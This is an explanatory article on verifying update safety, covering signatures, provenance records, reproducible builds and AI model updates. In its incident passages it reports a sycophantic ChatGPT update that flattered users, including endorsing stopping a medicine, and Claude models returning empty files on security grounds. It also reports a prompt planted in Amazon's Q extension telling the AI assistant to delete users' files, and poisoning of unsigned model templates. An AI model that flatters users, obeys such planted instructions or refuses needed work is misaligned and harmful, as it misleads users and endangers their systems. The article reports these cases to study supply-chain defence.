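# Verifying that software, firmware and AI model updates behave safely after installation

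## What an update changes and what "behaviourally safe" means

A software update is a change that a manufacturer or operator makes to the software or configuration of a system already in use. It can be a new version of a program, a patch for a security flaw, a changed setting, or new firmware, which is software stored in a device to start or control its hardware. In a product built on artificial intelligence (AI), it can also be a new model or a new instruction to the existing one. Cars, pacemakers, thermostats and chatbots all receive updates after people have come to depend on them, often over a network and with nobody watching the result. Engineers have good methods for proving that an update came from its maker and arrived undamaged, but proving that the updated system behaves safely is a separate and harder task.

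### From build to first use

ENISA's *Technical Advisory on Secure Update Mechanisms* (2026), a draft from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, divides the update process into seven steps: build, publish, check, retrieve, verify, install and record status. The agency took comments on the draft until 10 July 2026, according to OpenSSF's *Updates from Europe* (2026), a bulletin on European cybersecurity policy. The draft illustrates the steps with an invented thermostat. Version 1.0.0 of the thermostat's firmware has an input validation flaw, meaning it accepts data it should reject, and version 1.1.0 fixes it.

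The manufacturer builds the new firmware in a restricted environment, checks third-party components for known vulnerabilities and tests that the patch works without causing reliability or compatibility problems. It packages the firmware as a single file, the artefact. It then writes a manifest, a short file that lists the artefact's size, its hash (a fingerprint that changes if any byte changes), the thermostat models and versions that may install the update, an expiry time and a counter that guards against reinstalling old versions. The manufacturer signs the manifest with a private key and publishes the manifest, signature and artefact on a server.

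In the home, the thermostat fetches the manifest over an encrypted connection, compares the version with its own and downloads the artefact into a staging area. The running firmware stays untouched, so if the power fails during this stage, the device only has to try again. The device then checks that the signing key is authorised by a root key it has carried since manufacture, that the signature matches the manifest, that the hash matches the artefact, that the update's counter is no lower than its own, and that the update fits its model, version and configuration. If any check fails, installation stops. Otherwise the device writes the firmware into the idle one of two memory slots and switches over in one step, leaving the old version intact in the other slot. It raises its counter only after the new firmware has booted and passed health checks, and it logs the outcome.

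After an update, a thermostat must still be able to heat a house on a cold evening. ENISA's advisory recommends testing updates for instability and side effects, but it doesn't cover validating the patch itself.

In December 2015, Nest pushed out thermostat firmware 5.1.3 with a bug that, according to the company's co-founder, took about two weeks to appear. Thermostats then stopped responding, drained their batteries and left houses cold, as The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016) recounts. A health check at first boot would very probably have passed that firmware, because nothing had yet gone wrong.

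### The parts that can change

A device has several layers that its maker can update separately. The bootloader runs first and loads the rest. In ENISA's example, it also keeps a counter that the device uses to reject old versions. Firmware controls the hardware, applications add functions, and configuration holds the settings and rules that the other layers use.

An update to one part of a system can cause another part to fail. On 10 October 2025 Jeep sent an over-the-air update for the infotainment system of its 4xe plug-in hybrids, and some Wrangler drivers then lost power on the road, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. According to the manufacturer's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), incomplete communication between the telematics module and the hybrid control processor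 could make the processor reset, and a reset while driving could cut drive power without warning. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles. The regulator received more than 200 complaints within four days, though the manufacturer knew of no accidents or injuries. As an interim remedy, the manufacturer updated "the backend policy", apparently a configuration change, while engineers worked on the final fix.

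A change to configuration or data can also cause harm, even when the program stays the same. Antivirus software, for example, uses patterns called detection content to recognise malicious files. In a talk included in the National Academies' *Software Update as a Mechanism for Resilience and Security* (2017), Kevin Fu, a computer scientist then at the University of Michigan, described a Rhode Island hospital whose antivirus software misclassified a critical Windows file as malicious. The hospital's admission systems stopped, and it turned away all patients except those with gunshot wounds. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was similar, in that a faulty security update crashed computers on a large scale.

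AI products built on large language models have parts of their own. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. The system prompt is the operator's standing instruction, which the model receives before the user's words. Tools let the model search the web, run code or act on other systems, and safety filters block certain requests or answers. The serving stack is everything used to produce an answer from the stored weights, including the compiler, the numerical precision, the code that picks each word, the routing of requests and, strictly speaking, the system prompt.

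Operators have changed behaviour through most of these without altering the weights. On 7 July 2025 xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, and users soon accused it of a conservative bias. Fortune (2025) quotes the programmer Lucas Hansen on how quickly such a change can take effect without a full update. According to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code upstream of Grok restored discarded instructions late that evening, and the faulty version ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

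Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs in the serving stack that intermittently degraded the company's Claude models in August and early September 2025. InfoQ (2025) lists a routing error that hit 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour, a server misconfiguration that corrupted output, and a compiler fault that affected another model for almost two weeks.

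Changes to tools and filters affect behaviour in more obvious ways. A model that gains the ability to send email can carry out a fraud that it could previously only draft, and a looser filter lets through answers that the same weights would have produced before the update.

### Four claims about an installed update

People who call an update "verified" may mean any of four things. ENISA's thermostat example is a good precedent for separating them, because it lists the security claims the manufacturer would make and pairs each with its own evidence.

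| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The update is authentic | A code signature: proof that the holder of a given key approved exactly these bytes | The key holder may have approved a faulty version |
| It was built as stated | Build provenance: a signed record of the source, build system and steps | The stated source may contain the fault |
| The running system is the tested one | Remote attestation: a device's signed report of the software it has loaded; for AI services, checks on the serving stack | The tests may have missed the fault |
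| That system behaves safely | Tests and monitored use, judged against a stated requirement | Failures within the tolerated rate, and conditions nobody specified |

People have long assumed that authentic software is safe. Fu recalled in the National Academies volume that, in his student days, users felt no need to worry about a software package's security if it was signed. Yet an attacker could trick them into installing an old package with known flaws, and its signature would still be valid.

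A less obvious problem is that the build a company's staff use may differ from the one the public uses. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change made on 26 March 2026 to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The change was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for the company's engineers to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build.

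Signatures, provenance records and attestation matter to safety because they are used to check that a device runs exactly what the engineers tested. Without that match, the test results don't apply to the installed system. Even with it, the assurance they provide depends on how good the tests were and what the testers meant by "safe".

### A definition of behavioural safety

No test can show that a system is safe until someone has fixed three things: what the system must and must not do (the specification, S), the situations in which it has to comply (the operating environment, E), and how often it may fail (the tolerated failure rate, ε). A version v is then behaviourally safe if

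$$\Pr_{x \sim E}\,[\,v \text{ violates } S \text{ in situation } x\,] \le \varepsilon .$$

Serious harms need a smaller ε than trivial ones, so a usable definition sets a separate limit for each class of harm. For a thermostat, S might require that the room stay within a degree of the chosen temperature and that the heating never fail in freezing weather. E has to include weak batteries, unusual wiring and weeks of operation, because the Nest fault did not appear without them.

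Implanted heart devices illustrate all three elements. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports on a security update that physicians installed in about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators over two years. About 130 patients (0.032%) had complications, mostly discomfort from the backup pacing that runs during installation. About 16 patients (0.004%) had additional surgery, and about one (0.0002%) had a major harm such as fainting.

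The safety of an installation depended on the patient's condition at the time as much as on the reported rate of problems. For about three minutes during the update, the device paces at a fixed 67 beats a minute and cannot deliver high-voltage therapy, so the clinic's programming equipment will not install the update while a patient's heart is racing. An installation that is acceptable for a patient at noon could therefore be dangerous an hour later. The figures come from the manufacturer and mostly concern the installation, so they are little evidence of how the new firmware performs over the following years.

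### "No worse than before" and "safe enough"

Evaluators can judge a new version by either of two standards. The first requires that its failure rate exceed its predecessor's by no more than a small margin. The second requires that its failure rate not exceed ε, whatever the predecessor's rate was. An update can meet either standard and fail the other.

Whether an update is safe enough is a separate question from whether it behaves worse than the version it replaces. If the maker of ENISA's thermostat had issued a version 1.0.1 that only redrew the display, it would have behaved no worse than 1.0.0, but it would not have been safe enough because the input flaw would still have been open. If the old firmware lost heating once in a million days of use, the new one lost it twice, and the tolerated rate was ten times in a million days, the new firmware would be worse but still safe enough.

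Whether an update counts as safe can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. One example is OpenAI's update of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The version of 29 October 2026 gives shorter and less flattering answers. It also made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, the score adjusted for length fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder variant from 27.2 to 22.8. The update is therefore worse than the version from three weeks earlier but better, on factual errors, than the August model. OpenAI released the update, but neither comparison shows whether it was safe enough, because that depends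 on what error rate is tolerated.

Users may also set ε differently from the developer. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, after tests had shown that the lower setting gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits. Customers preferred the more intelligent results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

Counting the behaviours that changed does not show whether an update is safe. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, measures behavioural drift as the probability that the old and new versions treat the same request differently, for instance when one answers and the other abstains or passes the request to a person. Drift is not in itself a failure, because the new outcomes may be better, but somebody should inspect the requests that were treated differently. An update with zero drift can still be unsafe, since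 both versions may be wrong in the same way, or both may answer a request but give different answers. Average accuracy can also hide errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds that a new model can be more accurate on average and still get wrong some items that the old one got right.

### Why a learned model is harder to specify than a thermostat

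A thermostat reads a temperature and a setting and turns the heating on or off. Its maker can write down the right output for nearly every input, and when testing fails, it is mostly on E, the conditions nobody thought to try. For a language model, S itself is incomplete, because the model accepts and returns any text and the right answer can depend on who is asking and why.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gave the same programming tasks to several versions of Claude. When a prompt lacked some of the data it needed, an older model, Haiku 3.5, produced the requested structured file anyway, while three newer ones returned an empty file on security grounds. This change is a regression for a customer whose software expects a filled file, but a security reviewer might call it an improvement. The study was small and manual, but a larger sample would not settle which of them is right, because someone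 has to decide what the model should do.

In the same study, a database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The study suggests that a silent infrastructure change may have caused this, but chance could also explain it, since a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. For such a system, the probability in the definition has to cover repeated answers to the same prompt as well as different situations.

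Small changes in wording add to the difficulty. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), minor variations in a prompt may alter the output format and break the programs that read it. Anthropic had a more serious problem in April 2026, when it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of messages. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression, but performance later fell by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set, and the company withdrew the line four days after release. Few engineers would have thought to specify that a word limit on messages must not reduce code quality.

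Developers who cannot write S in full use substitutes, such as test scores or users' approval. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users. According to Infobae, the company said it had given too much weight to immediate ratings such as the thumbs-up. Users' approval had risen, but by one person's account, ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking a medicine.

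### The risk of not updating

Holding an update back until the evidence is complete leaves the old version running, with every flaw the update would fix. The right comparison is between the expected harm from installing now and the expected harm from running the old version during the delay. Fu said in the National Academies volume that an update can always do further harm, and that engineers have to weigh that against the risks already present in the field.

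Abbott's security update began with such a choice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had announced a vulnerability in 465,000 pacemakers. Its notice, reprinted by BioSpace, gave a 0.003% chance that the update would completely disable a device, or about 14 devices if all 465,000 were updated. The FDA asked doctors to discuss the update with each patient and consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker. Two years later, Abbott and the FDA still recommended the update for all eligible patients. Many had not yet received it, and about a quarter of active devices had the new firmware. Abbott gives no figure for the chance of an attack on a device without the update, so weighing the two risks means comparing a measured rate with a judgement.

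Delaying an update can do harm even when there is no attacker. Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* reports that in March 2026 the company announced software to stop a battery problem from putting some of its pacemakers into a fallback mode. The issue dated back to late 2024, and each further month of testing would have left the pacemakers with the fault for another month.

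Delaying security updates is probably becoming riskier. ENISA expects AI-assisted research, with tools such as Anthropic's Mythos, to increase the number of vulnerabilities that manufacturers have to patch. It advises them to ship security fixes separately from new functions where they can, so that there is less new behaviour to test before an urgent release.

Behaviour alone can be reason enough to update an AI model. OpenAI set 23 December 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT in favour of GPT-6.2, which it describes as better at protecting teenagers from unsafe conversations. Users quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* call the newer models worse at writing and at security research. The users' complaints are anecdotal and OpenAI is describing its own product, but they could both be right. In that case, keeping GPT-5.6 would mean keeping its weaker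 protection for teenagers as well as its better writing.

Nest's customers had good reason to distrust updates in January 2016, but the fix for their thermostats arrived as another automatic update, according to eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016).

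## What a code signature proves

A thermostat that installs updates automatically needs a way to distinguish its maker's files from everyone else's. A code signature provides one by showing whose key was used to sign a file. It doesn't show whether the file is any good, a question that MIT's *Software Trust* (2023), a set of course notes on how users know what software they are running, leaves for another chapter.

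### Hashes, keys and the signed manifest

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the function in ENISA's thermostat example, produces a 256-bit hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so comparing hashes is as good as comparing the files.

The manufacturer uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature from the data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that signature but cannot make a new one. In ENISA's example, the manifest contains the firmware's hash, so signing the manifest also covers the firmware.

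The manufacturer has two key pairs. It keeps the root private key offline and uses it only to approve other keys. The operational key signs routine releases, ideally inside a hardware security module, a device that uses a key without letting anyone copy it out. Starting from the root public key built into it, the thermostat checks three links:

$$\mathrm{Verify}(PK_{\text{root}}, PK_{\text{op}}, \sigma_1), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(PK_{\text{op}}, \text{manifest}, \sigma_2), \qquad H(\text{firmware}) = h$$

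Here $\sigma_1$ is the root key's signature on the operational public key, $\sigma_2$ is the operational key's signature on the manifest, and $h$ is the hash listed in the manifest.

Suppose attackers take over the download server. If they replace the firmware, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If they also edit the hash in the manifest, the manifest's signature fails verification. They can sign their own manifest with their own key and include the matching public key, but that key isn't signed by the root key, so the thermostat rejects the update. This is why ENISA can treat download servers and delivery networks as untrusted. The encrypted connection is an extra layer of protection, and breaking it alone should not let attackers install anything.

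If someone steals the operational key, the manufacturer can create a new one, approve it with the root key and send it out in an update. Replacing the root key takes a separate process, such as reinstalling the firmware or a factory reset, which is a good reason to keep the root key offline.

The signer is not always the developer. As MIT's notes explain, Android developers sign their own apps, while many Linux systems rely on a central repository that signs the packages it distributes. A third party inspects Windows device drivers and then signs them. A repository's signature proves that a package came from the repository, and the developer may never have used the signing key.

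### What The Update Framework and Uptane add

Signatures don't expire on their own. An attacker who sits between a device and its server can therefore answer every update request with an old signed manifest, without forging anything. The device finds no new update and keeps running software with a flaw that the maker has already fixed. Security engineers call this a freeze attack.

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for update systems that withstand this and several other attacks. Uptane adapts it to cars.

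| Protection | The attack it stops |
|---|---|
| Separate keys for approving other keys, listing updates and confirming the latest version | A thief who steals one key controls the whole update process |
| An expiry date on the metadata | An attacker keeps a device on an old version by repeating an old manifest |
| Version numbers that may only rise | An attacker offers an older signed release with a known flaw |
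| A signed record of which metadata belongs together | An attacker combines genuine files from different releases |
| Threshold signatures, such as two of three key holders | One stolen key or one dishonest employee is enough to approve a release |
| Two repositories that must agree (Uptane) | An intruder in the repository that directs a car's updates adds malicious software |

TUF's four main roles are root, targets, snapshot and timestamp. The timestamp role confirms what the latest version is. Its statements expire quickly, so somebody has to sign new ones often, and the key usually sits on a connected server where it is easier to steal. A thief with only that key could hide new updates for a while but couldn't distribute malware, because devices accept the list of valid files only from the holders of the targets key. A practical weakness of expiry dates is that the device has to know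 the date.

Cars need more because each contains many small computers, often from different suppliers. Uptane adds a director repository, which the car manufacturer uses to choose the software for each computer. A computer that performs full verification compares the director's instructions with the metadata in a separate image repository. An attacker who compromised only the director could send genuine software to the wrong computer but could not introduce new software.

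All of these protections concern who approved an update and when. *Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification* (Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues, 2026) points out that TUF does not consider attacks in which somebody tampers with a component the update depends on without compromising a signing key. The paper finds the same limit in SUIT, an internet standard for updating small connected devices. SUIT secures the update from the maintainer to the device, but the maintainer can still include a vulnerable component, deliberately or by accident.

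### Signing AI models

AI developers have adopted the same method. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) develops a model-signing tool that works with Sigstore, its project for signing software. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool's first full version in April 2025. The signature format followed in June, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

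The model-signing tool hashes every file in a bundle, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so nobody has to repackage a model that may take up hundreds of gigabytes. A bundle can include the weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers, which split text into the pieces a model reads. Verification fails if any listed file is changed. A company can sign with its own keys or use Sigstore's keyless option, in which the signer logs in with an account and the recipient checks that identity.

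By 2026 some publishers were signing their models, but checking the signatures had not become routine. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers download models, reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that enforcement remains manual on the servers that download them. A Sigstore add-on can insert the check before a model starts, and Red Hat ships a version of it, though operators have to label the workloads to cover. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October, was still labelled "Alpha".

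Publishers often sign only part of what determines a model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights or the packaged program but not the templates, the text and code that wrap a user's words before the model receives them. People edit templates after signing, and an attacker can do the same. The attack in that study would fail if the publisher signed the whole bundle and the operator verified it when the model runs. Open model hubs rarely work this way because their users expect to adapt templates.

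The system prompt and the rest of the serving stack normally fall outside the signature. The OMS description doesn't mention them, and an operator usually stores them apart from the model's files. A signature on Grok's weights would have stayed valid through the system prompt change of July 2025, as would one on Claude's weights through the compiler fault that affected its answers that summer. An operator could also sign its system prompt, but someone using a chatbot over the internet has no file to check. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the internet's standards body that Sigstore's model signatures cover files at rest and not the answers a model produces. The draft proposes signing each answer and tying it to a model version, but that would only identify which model had answered.

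### "It is signed, so it is safe"

Few engineers would defend this argument as it stands, but people rely on it whenever they install an update because the signature is valid. It has four unstated premises:

1. Nobody misused the signing key.
2. The signer knew what was in the file.
3. The signer tested it.
4. The test matched the user's setting.

A valid signature is not evidence for any of these premises, so each needs separate evidence. Putting their name to an update gives careful companies a reason to test it, but a careless company's signature passes the same check.

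Someone who steals a signing key can use it to make malware look legitimate, so manufacturers lock keys in hardware and require several signatures. But attackers may not need the key. In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of Amazon's Q Developer extension, an AI programming assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the company's build configuration contained a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public source code repository on GitHub, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in the next version.

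The extension almost certainly carried a valid signature. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025), published the month before, explains that the Marketplace signs every Visual Studio Code extension on publication and that the editor checks the signature at installation by default. Signing by the extension's own publisher was still only planned. If the normal process applied, the Marketplace signed the extension with its own key, and nobody had to steal that key. The premise about misuse therefore has to cover every credential that can be used to submit code for signing.

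**Knowledge of the contents.** In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders got into the build environment of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and inserted malicious code into updates that the company then unknowingly signed and sent to customers. The thermostat's checks would all have passed on such an update, because the manufacturer would have computed the hash from the altered file and signed it with the right key. ENISA notes that code delivered this way can run with elevated privileges on customers' systems.

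Threshold signatures would have helped little, because two people who approve whatever the build system produces are no more likely to notice hidden code than one. To detect the change, somebody would have had to compare the finished file with the source, which is the purpose of build provenance and independent rebuilding.

**Testing by the signer.** The malicious code in Amazon's extension did not run because it contained a syntax error, which AWS says prevented any changes to customers' systems. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the addition was a prompt telling the assistant to delete files and return the computer to a near-factory state. Such a prompt could do real damage if the assistant followed it, since extensions have the same permissions as the editor. Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* explains that they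 can read and write files and run other programs.

The syntax error reached customers, which suggests that nobody at Amazon had run that part of the release. The Marketplace, which signed the extension, scans extensions for malware and runs them in an isolated environment to look for malicious behaviour. Code that fails to run has no behaviour to detect, and antivirus engines may not recognise a request written in English as malware. Neither the signature nor the scan protected customers, who were lucky that the code failed to run. AWS withdrew the version and published its SHA-256 hash, which customers can use to identify copies of the bad file.

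Engineers can add some evidence about behaviour to a manifest, but each property takes extra work. Tacchella and colleagues add a list of formal proofs to the SUIT manifest. One kind of proof shows that the configuration still meets set constraints. Another shows that the program's possible execution paths are unchanged, and a third, weaker kind allows new paths as long as the old ones remain. The device, or a server it trusts, checks each proof and rejects the update if any fails. The group's prototype worked on real programs of different sizes. Such a proof could expose a call to a malicious function that an attacker had inserted. It would show that a thermostat's battery will last the winter only if somebody had stated that as a property and found a way to prove it.

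A test needs to match the setting in which the user runs the update. Nest's faulty firmware took about two weeks to fail, so a shorter test would have missed the problem. With AI models, the user may even be running a different file from the one tested. Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized versions, whose weights have been compressed, often to about four bits each and usually by someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026) argue in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the developer's signature on the original weights does not settle which compressed file a user should accept.

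Whoever compresses a model could sign the result, but the signature would only prove who made the file, and a dishonest person could sign an altered one. An outsider could instead repeat the compression and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in one popular format and found that none recorded enough information to do this. In a small trial on models from four repositories, they supplied settings that the publishers had left out and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one type of processor. Users had no practical way to check the published files, though the files were not necessarily wrong. Even an exact match would not prove that a file is safe, because compressing malicious weights honestly reproduces the harmful file. Liu and Tsai exclude this attack from their protocol.

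### The Notepad++ hijack

Updates still need signatures. The updater for Notepad++, a free text editor that many programmers use, did not properly verify what it downloaded. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* describes how suspected Chinese state-sponsored attackers broke into the project's shared hosting server in June 2025. They lost access to the server on 2 September but kept credentials for its internal services until 2 December. Those credentials could have let them continue redirecting update requests to their own servers, from which the updater would download and run their program.

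The attackers chose their victims carefully. Kaspersky observed infection attempts against about a dozen machines, including some at a government organisation in the Philippines and a financial organisation in El Salvador. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three organisations where incidents had begun with Notepad++.

A sound signature check would very probably have stopped the malicious installers, since nothing suggests that the attackers had the project's signing key. The project had signed its installers with a commercially issued certificate since version 8.8.7, but according to Notepad++ (2025), the updater didn't verify the installer's signature and certificate until version 8.8.9, released on 9 December.

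The probability that an update causes harm can be split according to whether the maker approved the file (A) or not:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{harm} \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

A signature check makes $P(\neg A)$, the chance that an update is unapproved, small. That term accounted for almost all the risk to the people whose updates the attackers redirected. But the check does not reduce $P(\text{harm} \mid A)$, the chance that an approved update does harm. In both the SolarWinds attack and the Nest failure, the harm came from an approved update.

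Checking the installer leaves a smaller gap, because attackers who control the server's reply can still point the updater to an older, genuine installer with known flaws, unless the updater rejects old versions. The project has since started signing the reply too, and version 8.9.2 checks the signature, as donho announced in *Notepad++ v8.9.2 Release*. This stops attackers from forging a reply, but they could still resend an old signed one unless it carries an expiry date or version number that the updater enforces.

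## What build provenance adds and where it stops

A build provenance record can expose changes like the one the SolarWinds intruders made before the company signed its software. Anyone who receives an update can compare its record with how the maker normally builds releases.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a common format for these records. It is an open specification from OpenSSF, the foundation behind the model-signing tool.

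### The record, field by field

If the maker of ENISA's thermostat published a SLSA record for firmware 1.1.0, the build platform, meaning the service that compiles the firmware, would write and sign it. The fields would look roughly like this:

| Field | In the thermostat's record | What a recipient can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The hash of firmware 1.1.0 | Does this record belong to this file? |
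| Build type | The standard release procedure | How should the other fields be read? |
| External parameters | The repository, branch and release script | Did somebody request the expected build? |
| Internal parameters | Settings chosen by the platform | What would help to debug or repeat the build? |
| Resolved dependencies | The exact source revision, compiler and libraries | What did the build fetch? |
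| Builder | The identity of the build platform | Whom does the recipient have to trust? |
| Metadata | A run number, with start and finish times | Which run made this file? |
| By-products | Build logs | What else can investigators look at? |

SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted because they come from whoever requested the build, and it requires recipients to verify them. The list of dependencies is compiled on a best-effort basis, even at the highest build level, so the build may have used a library that isn't listed.

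The builder field matters most because all the other fields are only as trustworthy as the build platform it names. An earlier version of the SLSA specification states that "there is no option but to trust the builder". Recipients also have to check that the signer is allowed to sign for that platform. For example, GitHub may sign records for its own build service but not for Google's.

Even a genuine provenance record protects recipients only if they compare it with what they expect. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes an attacker who copies a project's repository, adds malicious code and builds the copy on the project's usual platform. The platform correctly records the copy as the source. A recipient who checks only the signature will accept the file. They would reject it if they also checked that the recorded repository was the official one.

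### Build levels 1 to 3

SLSA's *Security levels* ranks builds by the kind of tampering they resist.

| Level | Requirement | What a recipient can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | How does the producer claim to have built this? |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Did that platform make the record, and has anyone changed the file since? |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and from its signing keys | Could another build, or code inside this one, have corrupted the result or forged the record? |

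Level 1 helps catch mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong branch, but SLSA's *Build* track guide calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". Moving from level 2 to level 3 shifts the recipient's trust from every developer who can influence the build to the build platform. A SLSA draft also describes a planned separate track for detecting tampering with the machines that run the builds.

All three levels describe how the build platform turned source code into a file. Nest's faulty thermostat firmware could have had level 3 provenance and still drained the batteries.

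### in-toto, transparency logs and reproducible builds

A release usually involves more steps than the build. in-toto, a framework that began at New York University, covers the whole sequence. The project's owner signs a plan that lists each step, such as writing, testing, building and packaging, and who may carry it out. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A verifier then checks that the steps join up:

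$$H(\text{output of step } i) = H(\text{input of step } i+1)$$

Verification with in-toto establishes whether the authorised people and machines carried out the planned steps in order, and whether anyone changed the files between steps. If one of the steps is a test, the record proves that somebody ran it, but not that the test was a good one. SLSA uses in-toto's file format for its own records.

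A transparency log is a public list of signed records that anyone can add to but nobody should be able to remove anything from. The log's operator combines the hashes of all entries into a single hash and publishes it, so deleting or editing an old entry would change a value that outsiders have already seen. People can use the log to check whether a signer made a record public and whether everyone sees the same record. The log accepts records of malicious releases as well as honest ones, but maintainers can watch it for releases they didn't make, and investigators can consult it later.

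Reproducible builds answer a narrower question: does this source really produce exactly these bytes? Somebody independent of the maker takes the source $s$ and the same tools and settings $t$, builds the software again and compares the result with the published artefact $a$:

$$H(\mathrm{Build}(s, t)) = H(a)$$

Before comparing two builds, developers have to remove anything that varies between them, such as timestamps or the order of files. Unlike provenance, the comparison doesn't require trusting the original build platform. A clean rebuild would expose code that an intruder had added during the original build. But if the malicious code is in the source or in a library that both builds use, the two files will match and the comparison won't reveal it.

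### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack develops free components for building websites and distributes them through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* cites a figure from the security company Socket of more than 12 million weekly downloads for one of the affected packages. The project used trusted publishing, in which the release pipeline obtains a short-lived credential for each run, so nobody stores a permanent npm password, and npm attaches provenance to the result.

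TanStack's *Postmortem* describes how an outsider got code into that pipeline. The attacker proposed a change to the project, and an automated check ran the attacker's code with more access than it should have had. The code left altered files in a storage area that the release pipeline also used. About eight hours later, a maintainer merged two ordinary contributions from other people. The pipeline started and loaded the altered files, and the attacker's code could then take the publishing credential.

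Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Installing one of them ran a program that stole passwords and keys and tried to add itself to other packages the victim maintained. According to SLSA, the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also a victim that day. The company says its investigators later found "no evidence of code tampering" in the software it delivers to users.

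All the usual provenance checks would have passed, because the records accurately listed the expected build service, repository, release script and branch. A customer who compared every field with its expected value would still have installed the malware.

The malicious code broke the project's ordinary tests in both runs, so the pipeline skipped its publishing step as designed. But the attacker's code was already running and published the packages directly. TanStack counts the broken tests as luck, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. SLSA points out that both runs ended with the status "failure", so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

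TanStack had no such alert and learned of the compromise from outside. According to its postmortem, a researcher posted a full analysis about 20 minutes after the packages were published, but the postmortem's timeline puts the post at about 19:50, 24 to 30 minutes after they appeared. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, credits an automated tool at his company, StepSecurity, with detecting the attack. In either case, the evidence came from examining the packages themselves. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of them because npm doesn't let publishers remove packages that others depend on, so it had to mark them as unsafe and wait for npm's staff to remove them.

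### The dispute over level 3

The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes Kurmi as saying that the compromised packages had valid SLSA level 3 provenance, making this the first documented npm worm (self-spreading malware) to achieve that. Many readers concluded that level 3, SLSA's highest build level, had failed.

The SLSA project replied that the records were cryptographically valid but the build was not a level 3 build. npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. Level 3 requires a platform to guarantee that

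- no build can plant false entries in a cache that another build uses;
- no build can reach the platform's secrets, such as its signing key;
- no build can affect the environment of a later one.

The attack broke all three rules. On SLSA's account, a platform that enforced them would have stopped it at the cache.

The reply successfully defends the specification, because nobody has shown that a build meeting the level 3 rules was corrupted in this way, and the rules are aimed at exactly this method. It also gives maintainers a practical step, moving to a platform that isolates its builds. On GitHub this means using a shared release script controlled by someone else, and SLSA acknowledges that maintainers must then trust whoever controls it.

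The reply is less helpful to people deciding whether to install a package. A company that specialises in build security took these records for level 3, so ordinary customers are unlikely to do better. The record has no separate field for the level, so recipients have to work it out from the builder's identity and documentation. The reply is also somewhat circular, because level 3 is defined by isolation that works, and any successful attack of this kind shows that the platform wasn't level 3. The TanStack case is therefore not evidence about how well real level 3 platforms resist attack.

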